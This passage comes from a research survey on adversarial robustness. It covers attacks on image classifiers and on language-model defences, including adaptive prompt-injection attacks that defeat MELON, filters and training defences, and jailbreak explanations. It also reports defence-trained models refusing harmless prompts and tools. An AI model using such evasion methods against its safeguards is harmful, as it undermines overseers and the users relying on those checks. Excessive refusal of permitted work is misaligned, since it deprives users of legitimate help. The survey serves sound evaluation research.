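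The choice of attacks can determine which training method scores higher. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training over L∞ training because it gave the ResNet-50 a UA2 of 13.9% instead of 10.0%. That advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, on which the L2-trained model scored 39.7% and the L∞-trained model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they averaged 10.2% and 10.4%. The 2023 figures alone are therefore weak support for the recommendation, though it may still be right, since the paper's 2019 version also favoured L2 training with a partly different set of attacks.

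Statisticians cannot put a margin of error on how well a model's score on the eight ImageNet-UA attacks would hold for other attacks. Because Timm and colleagues drew variants at random from a space they had defined, they could estimate how many universal jailbreaks their tests might have missed. The eight image attacks could not be drawn this way, because nobody has a list of all possible image attacks. Repeating the ImageNet-UA test with different random starting points changed two models' scores by about 0.1 points or less, which shows that the score is precise for those eight attacks but not that it would hold for others.

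Supporters of held-out tests can reply that the usual alternative is worse, since it tests a model only on the attack it trained on. A varied sample of attacks can expose a defence that works against just one kind of change, even if it cannot prove that a defence works in general. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls robustness a negative goal because the defender would have to show that no attack succeeds. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) accept that a single model is unlikely to resist every present and future attack, and they propose also judging a defence by how quickly its developer can repair it.

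### Does a low score mean danger?

UA2 gives each attack a weight of one eighth, but no evidence suggests that attackers are as likely to use coloured polygons as compression artefacts. A model could have a low UA2 and face little danger in practice if nobody ever uses the attacks that defeat it. The framework behind MultiRobustBench allows for this. If the tester knows how often attackers use each attack P, the expected error is

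Σ Pr(P) × error(P).

For most systems, nobody knows how likely each attack is. Estimates would also be unreliable, because attackers change their methods when a defence blocks the old ones. An attack may be rare today only because an easier one still works. A low score is therefore better read as evidence that attackers have options than as a forecast of how often the model will fail.

Worst-case scores don't require probabilities, but they can only fall or stay the same as attacks are added to the test. A large enough collection will probably contain an attack that defeats every model, and the score will then no longer distinguish a fairly good defence from a useless one. Scores from different collections are also not comparable. Separate results for each attack, which both benchmarks provide, are more useful to a developer than any single number. For example, someone protecting a photo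 service that recompresses every upload can look first at the JPEG results.

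## Why does protection against one attack not carry over to another?

In both image benchmarks, models hardened against one kind of noise did badly against most other attacks. Part of the reason is geometry. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, consists of 150,528 values, each scaled from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the change stays within an L∞ limit of 8/255, but its L2 size is

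8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2,

which is far beyond an L2 limit of 5. If the attacker instead changes a single value from 0 to 1, the L2 size is only 1, but the L∞ size is also 1, about 32 times the limit. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so training on one leaves part of the other untouched.

The L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, differs from L∞ even more. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and researchers often allow an L1 size of 12, which is enough to change twelve values across their full range. Noise that moves every value by 8/255 has an L1 size of about 96.

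Geometry explains why training against one set of perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to another, but not why it sometimes reduces that robustness. For example, Engstrom and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained to resist L∞ perturbations was less robust to rotations and shifts than an ordinary one.

### A task with no good defence

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, offer an explanation based on a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees d + 1 numbers:

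- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- Each of x₁, …, x_d comes from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

x₀ is one strong clue, and the others are weak clues that help only when added together. Suppose p₀ is 95%, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time. The sum of the weak clues has a mean of +200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time.

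An L∞ attacker who can change every number by up to 2η, or 0.04, can make the weak clues look exactly like those of the other class, but can hardly affect x₀. An L1 attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but would need a total of 400 to shift all the weak clues that far. A model that relies on x₀ is therefore protected against the L∞ attacker but not the L1 attacker, and the reverse is true of a model that relies on the sum of the weak clues.

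Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, however clever, can do well against both:

1. Take an input of class +1 and shift its weak clues. Its strong clue still favours +1, but its weak clues now favour −1.
2. Take an input of class −1 and flip its strong clue. Again the strong clue favours +1 and the weak clues favour −1.
3. These two altered inputs have exactly the same probability distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. An answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.
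4. The same is true with the classes exchanged. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong clue favours +1 and the weak ones −1, and let q be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Then

accuracy under the L∞ attack = ½ (1 + p − q),

accuracy under the L1 attack = ½ (1 + q − p).

The two accuracies add up to 100%, so a classifier that is 90% accurate against the first attacker can be at most 10% accurate against the second. The average cannot exceed 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer.

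Tramèr and Boneh note that the argument extends to other pairs of norms Lp and Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p less than 2. They also prove a similar result for L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. If the numbers form a grid, shifting it moves the strong clue away from the position where the classifier relies on it. With N possible positions, the average error is at least ½ − O(1/√N), a bound that approaches 50% as N grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

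The proof assumes that both attacks are large enough to reverse the clues they target. If the L∞ limit were well below 2η, the weak clues would keep some of their value. The proof also assumes that no third kind of clue survives both attacks. Photographs must contain such clues, because people can usually recognise them after either attack. Tramèr and Boneh accept that their task is much simpler than real data. They hypothesise that current models rely on superficial patterns that behave like the clues in the task, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

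### How much protection carries over?

Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They trained some on one of three kinds of noise and others on all three. The table gives the accuracy of each in percent.

| Training | Unaltered digits | L∞ ≤ 0.3 | L1 ≤ 10 | L2 ≤ 2 | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
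| L∞ noise | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 noise | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 noise | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, average | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, worst case | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Training on L∞ noise gave no protection against L1 noise, while training on either L1 or L2 noise protected fairly well against the other. If there were no trade-off, one model could match each specialist on the attack it was trained against, and union accuracy could reach 71.8%, but the best model reached 52.4%.

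Some of this shortfall has a cause specific to the digit images, which are mostly black background. The L∞-trained network learned filters that ignore any value below about 0.3, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 could not activate them by brightening a black pixel. An L1 or L2 attacker can make larger changes, but the gradient is zero until a pixel passes the threshold, so a gradient search can't identify which pixels to brighten. Under the L2 limit, this network was 78.1% accurate against projected gradient descent but only 14.0% accurate against a search that did not use gradients. The models trained on all three attacks learned the same kind of filter, so their training had partly taught them to make the L1 and L2 searches fail rather than to resist L1 and L2 changes.

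The trade-off was milder on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh limited L∞ noise to 4/255 and L1 noise to about 7.8. The L∞-trained model was 71.0% accurate against L∞ noise and 16.4% accurate against L1 noise. The L1-trained model was 66.2% accurate against L1 noise and 53.4% accurate against L∞ noise, so much more protection carried over from L1 to L∞ than from L∞ to L1. Training on the worse of the two attacks gave a union accuracy of 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% possible without a trade-off.

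*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), by Kang and colleagues, was an early test on larger photographs. They ran 32 attacks of five types against models adversarially trained on 100 ImageNet categories. Training on smooth warps gave little protection against other attacks and sometimes made a model more vulnerable to them.

More recent work confirms that protection carries over unevenly. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 model and measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. Training on Lp noise helped against most "semantic" attacks, such as simulated weather, but training on most semantic attacks weakened the model against Lp noise. Overall, the losses slightly exceeded the gains.

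*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened classifiers. Their average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points lower than their accuracy under L∞ noise alone, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. The L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 noise. A developer who chose a model by its L∞ score would therefore overestimate its protection against other noise.

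### Training on several attacks at once

An obvious remedy is to train on every attack the developer knows. Let S₁(x), S₂(x) and S∞(x) be the perturbation sets for the three norms. Average training minimises the mean of the three worst losses:

minimise over θ: E[ ⅓ Σₚ max over x′ in Sₚ(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Worst-case training counts only the largest of the three:

minimise over θ: E[ maxₚ max over x′ in Sₚ(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

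The second formula matches an attacker who picks the best attack for each picture, so it should give higher union accuracy. In practice the developer has to run a separate search in each set, and a weak search in one of them can spoil the result. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the searches into one, which they call multi steepest descent:

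1. Start from the unaltered picture.
2. Make three candidates by taking one step suited to each norm. The L∞ step moves every value by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only a few values with large gradients.
3. Project each candidate back into its own perturbation set.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and repeat from step 2. After 50 rounds (on CIFAR-10), train on the result.

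The search can therefore start with one kind of noise and switch to another if the second does more damage. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | L∞ ≤ 0.03 | L2 ≤ 0.5 | L1 ≤ 12 | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 noise | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 noise | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
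| Worst case, separate searches | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average, separate searches | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Multi steepest descent tripled the union accuracy of L∞ training and lost less than three points against L∞ noise. It also beat the L2-trained model against L2 noise, so training on an extra attack doesn't always weaken a model against the others. It lost more on unaltered pictures, where it was nine points less accurate than the L2-trained model. The L1-trained model did much worse than Tramèr and Boneh's. It had learned to resist the gradient search used in its training, scoring 69.1% against it, but its accuracy collapsed against searches that did not use gradients.

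Joint training takes more computing, roughly in proportion to the number of attacks if each has its own search. According to *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), picking one attack at random for each picture takes about as much computing as training on a single attack but gives less protection than worst-case training.

Training against several attacks at once can also be hard to get right. When Maini and colleagues tried many training settings on MNIST, worst-case training with separate searches exceeded 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of runs, while multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about two fifths. Their best MNIST model scored 58.4% in their own tests and 65.2% in tests modelled on Tramèr and Boneh's less thorough ones. The second score is the fair one to compare with the earlier 52.4%.

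Maini and colleagues also tried leaving L2 noise out of the training on MNIST. Accuracy against an L2 gradient search fell by only 2%. The geometry suggests why. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits, an L2 change of 0.5 concentrated on one value is well within the L1 limit of 12. The same change spread evenly over the picture moves each value by about 0.009, well within the L∞ limit. Jiang and Singh note that most L2 changes between these extremes are mixtures of allowed L1 and L∞ changes. Protection can therefore carry over to a new attack that lies between two known ones. (The MNIST result needs some caution, since gradient searches are unreliable there.)

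Warps and rotations do not lie between kinds of noise in this way, and an attacker can also mix them with noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who divides one budget between two attacks, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed noise. A CIFAR-10 model trained on the worse of rotations and L∞ noise was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one of them, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing L1 and L∞ noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that mixing two kinds of Lp noise gives no advantage against a linear classifier. Neural networks are often close to linear near a given picture, but rotating a picture is not like adding a little noise to it.

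### Is the trade-off a law?

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem applies to their artificial task. If a similar limit held for photographs, training methods that reached it could only improve one kind of robustness by giving up some of another. So far, methods have kept improving on several measures at once, so at least part of the loss in the early experiments came from the training.

One cause of that loss is forgetting. When Jiang and Singh trained a model hardened against L∞ noise on L1 noise, it lost much of its L∞ robustness after a single pass through the data. To reduce this forgetting, they took the pictures that the model still classified correctly under the L∞ attack and trained it to give similar predictions for the same pictures under the L1 attack. Models that were already hardened and then trained further with this method reached union accuracies of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1%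 on ImageNet. *S2O* (2026) added a term based on the statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's training, and reports the best union accuracy so far for two sets of limits on CIFAR-10. It used a ResNet-18, so the gain did not require a very large network.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a model with several expert networks and a router that decides how to use them for each picture. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, its union accuracy was 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for multi steepest descent. It was also the most accurate against each of the three kinds of noise, and it raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to 73.58%. The older method therefore can't have been at the limit of what is possible, although the gap between 73.58% and 39.65% is still large. (Scores from different papers need checking before comparison. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, uses "union robustness"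 for the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy, which is usually higher than union accuracy.)

More data may narrow the gap too. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 models were evidently large enough to fit their training data, reaching 100% accuracy on it, but their union accuracy on new pictures was only about 60%. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the models memorised pictures because they could not learn features that resist both attacks. A larger, more varied training set would make memorising harder, but it would help only if such features exist and training can find them.

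Limited evidence suggests that more training data helps models resist several types of attack at once. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained models on L1, L2 and L∞ noise together. Robust accuracy was lower than with a single attack, but adding training pictures reduced the errors on both attacked and unaltered pictures. The experiments used at most 10,000 training pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 93.68%. But this model was trained against only one type of attack, so the result doesn't show that more data can remove the conflict between types.

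Evidence on model size is mixed. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) took 40 pretrained networks, trained them further on L∞ noise alone, and tested them on L1 noise, L2 noise and ordinary corruptions such as blur. Larger networks did better overall, and their rankings were more consistent across tests. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.61 for small networks, 0.68 for medium ones and 0.85 for large ones. A high correlation means that the networks that do best in one test tend to do best in the others, even if all of them do worse in some tests. On two of the six datasets, the best network stayed above 80% accuracy in every test.

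That result is hard to reconcile with a general law, but the study covers a narrow range. The networks had between 5 and 90 million parameters, the datasets were small, and none of the tests used adversarial warps or recolouring. The pattern also didn't hold on one dataset, where the small networks had a higher correlation than the large ones. In MultiRobustBench, which did include warps, larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. Pretraining on large collections may explain some of the difference, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

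For L1, L2 and L∞ noise, the size of the trade-off seems to depend largely on training methods, data and perhaps model size. The case for this is weaker for warps and other changes that are not simple noise. A more decisive experiment would be to train some models against a single attack and others against several, at several model sizes, with the same data and computing at each size, and measure how far the jointly trained models fall short of the specialists. If the shortfall shrank towards zero as models and datasets grew, the trade-off would look like a temporary limitation. If it levelled off above zero, that would suggest the trade-off is partly inherent in classifying photographs, as it is in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, although human sight suggests otherwise.

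## Why do defences that pass their own tests fail later?

Some defences fail because the attacker uses a kind of change that the developer left out, such as a rotation against a model hardened to noise. Many others have failed against attacks within the perturbation set that the developer chose. The developer had searched that set badly, so the defence looked stronger than it was.

### Ten detectors

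By 2017, several groups were trying to detect and reject attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on this approach, against an attacker who did not know a detector was present and against one who knew exactly how it worked.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers expected even against the first attacker, who simply used a stronger attack than the designers had tried. One detector caught 99% of the images made with two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary images.

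The informed attacker beat all ten by making the detector part of the search. For one detector, Carlini and Wagner solved

minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_det(x′)).

The first term keeps the change small, ℓ is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer, ℓ_det is low when the detector accepts the image, and c sets the balance. Five of the ten detectors added no protection against such attacks. Three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

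The best detector ran the classifier about 30 times with randomly chosen parts switched off, and rejected any image on which the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the problem to their own formula, which was badly suited to gradient descent, and wrote a new one that aimed to fool many randomised copies of the classifier at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. If the designers had stopped after the same first attempt, they would have reported in good faith that their detector worked.

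### Gradient masking

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which left the model vulnerable but stopped its gradients from helping an attacker find the weak points. The paper's attacks broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their robustness claims held up.

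Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, shows how masking works. It replaces each colour value between 0 and 1 with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for higher values, like mercury rising in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes 1111110000 and 0.71 becomes 1111111000. An attacker limited to changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.031, can alter the code by moving the value from 0.68 to 0.71. But a tiny change, such as from 0.68 to 0.681, doesn't alter the code, so the gradient at 0.68 is zero. Projected gradient descent relies on that gradient, which gives no indication that a larger step would change the code.

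The designers knew this and wrote a special attack for their encoding, which left a model defended only by the encoding 50% accurate on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer, but replaced its sudden steps with smooth ramps to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful. Their attack reduced the model's accuracy to 1% with only half the permitted noise.

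The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure with the designers' attack but measured only 30% with their own. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The model had trained on attacks that were too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

Randomness can also hide gradients. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers called an attack covering many of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

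Masking often leaves traces in ordinary test results. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single step along the gradient works better than many small steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none.
- Raising the limit on the change does not make the attack more successful.

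The results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign, a black-box attack that works better than a white-box one. Images made to fool a different model cut the defence's accuracy to 67%, although its designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have been poor. DINOv2 showed the fifth sign in Kaufmann and colleagues' first tests with L∞ noise.

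### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Researchers responded to this criticism by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Hardly any did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from three leading conferences. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

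Some designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise the wrong quantity. If a loss can rise without bringing the image closer to being misclassified, even a perfect search may return an image that the model labels correctly. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning by a person, because no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences.

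They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the count is not a failure rate for all defences. The ICLR 2018 study is better evidence of that rate because it covered every eligible paper at one conference. In both studies, the attackers kept to each defence's stated threat model, so all of these attacks count as foreseen under Dai and colleagues' definition.

### Twelve defences for language models

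Many researchers who developed defences for language models tested them in ways that image researchers had already found inadequate. They used a static test set of published attacks, or ran a general attack algorithm without adapting it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 such defences of four types:

- Prompting defences change the text given to the model. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds wording optimised against known jailbreaks.
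- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model further on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate classifiers that block suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write new texts. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways, choosing for each defence the methods they thought most likely to work:

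- The gradient attack estimates which changes of wording would help. They used it only against RPO, because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write attacks. In each session, the model makes five attempts and sees the system's response and a score after each one.
- The search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the promising ones, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.
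- The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Some of the largest reversals involved the training defences. Attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with planted instructions. The search attack raised that rate to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. It also got past Data Sentinel every time.

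The table covers the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues added to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo.

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
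| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard held up best, at 71% with Gemini and between 49% and 64% with three other models. But it blocked a lot of legitimate work, and the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. A version with fewer false alarms might well let more attacks through.

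On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even when the model had no defence, so it could not have shown whether adding one helped. The search attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases.

On GPT-5 Mini, the Spotlighting defence cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, and Model Armor cut it to 56%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget to overcome this resistance, but they did not test that.

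The human contestants beat every challenge, although nobody told them which defence they were facing. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants together in 100%. Much of that lead came from the number of contestants. The best of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

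Automated scoring was also unreliable. Against StruQ, for example, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The study left out defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any outside material. In most of the study's scenarios, planted text could not have changed such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. These defences suit fewer tasks, but because it left them out, the study does not show that every kind of defence fails.

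### Weak tests or new attacks?

Nasr and colleagues say they needed no fundamentally new attack, only existing ideas applied carefully to each defence. The defence MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again, since those actions must come from planted text. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence. When the attacking model knew how MELON worked, it wrote instructions that applied only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

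Most of these failures are therefore evidence of weak testing, not of unforeseeable attacks. Hindsight exaggerates this a little, because the search relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not exist when Spotlighting came out in March 2024. Spotlighting's developers could not have run exactly this test, but they could have asked people to try to break the defence, and people succeeded without such a tool.

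Before publishing a defence, developers can also adapt attacks to it. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *TriShieldRAG* with a defence for chatbots that look up documents before answering. One layer screens new documents, a second ranks them by how trustworthy they seem, and a third compares the answers of three language models. The three layers cut the success rate of a published attack that plants false documents from 79% to 1%.

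Mohanty and colleagues then changed only the formatting of the planted documents. All 500 documents they tested passed the first layer. The attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence. The remaining layers failed together because both relied on the same retrieved documents. In some tests, the three models' agreement reached 96% while the attack succeeded nearly every time. A fourth model reading the same documents would probably not have helped much.

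### Shortcuts

Weak testing kept developers from noticing that these defences were fragile. One likely cause of the fragility itself is shortcut learning. During training, a model may learn to rely on a superficial feature that happens to separate attacks from ordinary inputs, instead of on what makes an attack harmful.

Carlini and Wagner found an early case among the ten detectors they studied. One detector relied on a statistical difference between attacked and ordinary pictures of handwritten digits. The difference arose because the edges of these pictures are almost always pure black, and attacks left faint marks there. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the edges are not black. Even on digits, an attacker could probably have avoided detection by leaving the edges unchanged.

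Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for similar shortcuts in defences against prompt injection. Let z be the label "attack" or "harmless" in the training data, and let φ(x) be a surface feature of the text x, such as the presence of a certain word. Li and colleagues expect a shortcut when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent of x; z),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. If the word predicts the label well enough, the model can do well in training without learning to recognise harmful intent. They tested for three shortcuts, using only harmless prompts so that every refusal was a mistake.

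The first shortcut was position, since attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted refusals for each. The ordinary Llama 3 model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After StruQ training, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Mistral, another open-weight model, refused about 1% of the first and 90% of the second after training with SecAlign, a related method. This is strong evidence that the models relied on position, because the second question was as harmless as the first.

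The second shortcut was vocabulary. Li and colleagues tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. Protect AI, a commercial filter, refused 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts. Lakera Guard, another commercial filter, refused 58.5%, compared with 9.1%. The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways. When the researchers removed the suspicious words, Protect AI's refusal rate fell to 23.8%, but Lakera Guard's fell only to 47.7%. The words therefore seem to explain most of the effect for Protect AI but only a small part for Lakera Guard. The effect was much smaller or absent in the models with defence training.

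The third was topic. StruQ training lowered Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions from 31.6% to 12.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to subjects missing from the training data. But they did not compare covered subjects with uncovered ones, so the training may have damaged the model in general.

False refusals alone do not show that a defence misses attacks, but *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) measured both. Li co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent confirmation. Li and Zhao gave models 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts. Many of the attacks avoided words typical of attacks, for example by encoding the request or wrapping it in a story. An ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters caught 82.7% of the attacks and refused none of the harmless texts. After StruQ training, it caught 37.4% of the attacks and refused 70.5% of the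 harmless texts. After SecAlign training, it caught 26.7% and refused 24.6%.

These percentages probably overstate how often defence training backfires, because Li and Zhao built the test set around particular kinds of failure, including attacks that the ordinary model refused and a defended one accepted. Meta SecAlign, a later version of the method, had more moderate results. It caught 68.0% of attacks, compared with 79.6% for the ordinary model it was built on, and refused almost no harmless texts. But it still missed about 53% of plain harmful requests, compared with about 3% of attacks that told it to drop its restrictions, which often contain familiar jailbreak words.

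Defence training also made the models worse agents. Li and Zhao gave them 97 harmless tasks and recorded the first action, before the agent had read any outside material that could contain an attack. The ordinary Llama 3 model produced a valid action 97% of the time. After StruQ training it did so 23% of the time, mostly because the output was malformed, and after SecAlign training 53% of the time, because the model refused to use its tools. A test that counts only refused attacks would miss this damage, and could even give the damaged models higher scores.

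Rules written by people can be just as superficial. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested an agent safety system that combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement. The system caught all 176 harmful cases in one benchmark with no false alarms, but stopped only 4 of 27 planted instructions (14.8%) on AgentDojo. Many of its rules detected dangerous computer commands, whereas the AgentDojo attacks misused ordinary tools for sending money or email. The AgentDojo attacks were not much harder to recognise, since a general language model with no special rules scored 62.7% on the first benchmark and 59.3% on AgentDojo. With only 27 cases, the safety system's true rate on AgentDojo could be anywhere from about 6% to 33%, which is still far below its 100% on the first benchmark.

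### Safety training that covers too little

In *Jailbroken*, an earlier paper that also concerns the limits of training data, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, the attacker may ask the model to begin its answer agreeably. Training has discouraged the model from refusing instructions that look as harmless as this one, but an answer that begins with agreement tends to continue with it.

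The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text and its safety behaviour from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a request in a rare language or an unusual encoding even though its safety training contained nothing similar. More capable models understand a wider range of requests, so their safety training has to cover more kinds of request.

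Kumar and Maple's coding experiment fits this explanation, since the models' refusals in conversation did not carry over to a long programming project. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to combined attack techniques, and reports experimental evidence that techniques a model resists separately can succeed together. However, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still do not understand well enough why safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks.

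Mismatched generalisation accounts for failures that better testing might not have revealed. Stronger testing would have exposed the flaws in most of the image and language-model defences described above, but it helps less against an attack by a route the tester has not considered. For example, a developer who runs a strong search for attacks in chat messages may never think to test attacks made through a programming project.

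### Do real attackers work this way?

Some researchers argue that the attackers in these studies hardly exist. Apruzzese and colleagues summed up this view in 2022 as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team worked with people in industry and could not identify any attacker who computed gradients.

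The argument is strongest for systems that outsiders cannot examine. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that attackers normally cannot access the gradients of a company's intrusion detector or easily query it. They also cannot alter network traffic as freely as the pixels of an image, because its features constrain one another. The paper argues that defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit here. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) earlier questioned whether the standard research threat model fits deployed systems, whose attackers have other methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe phishing pages whose makers used no gradients, which supports this view.

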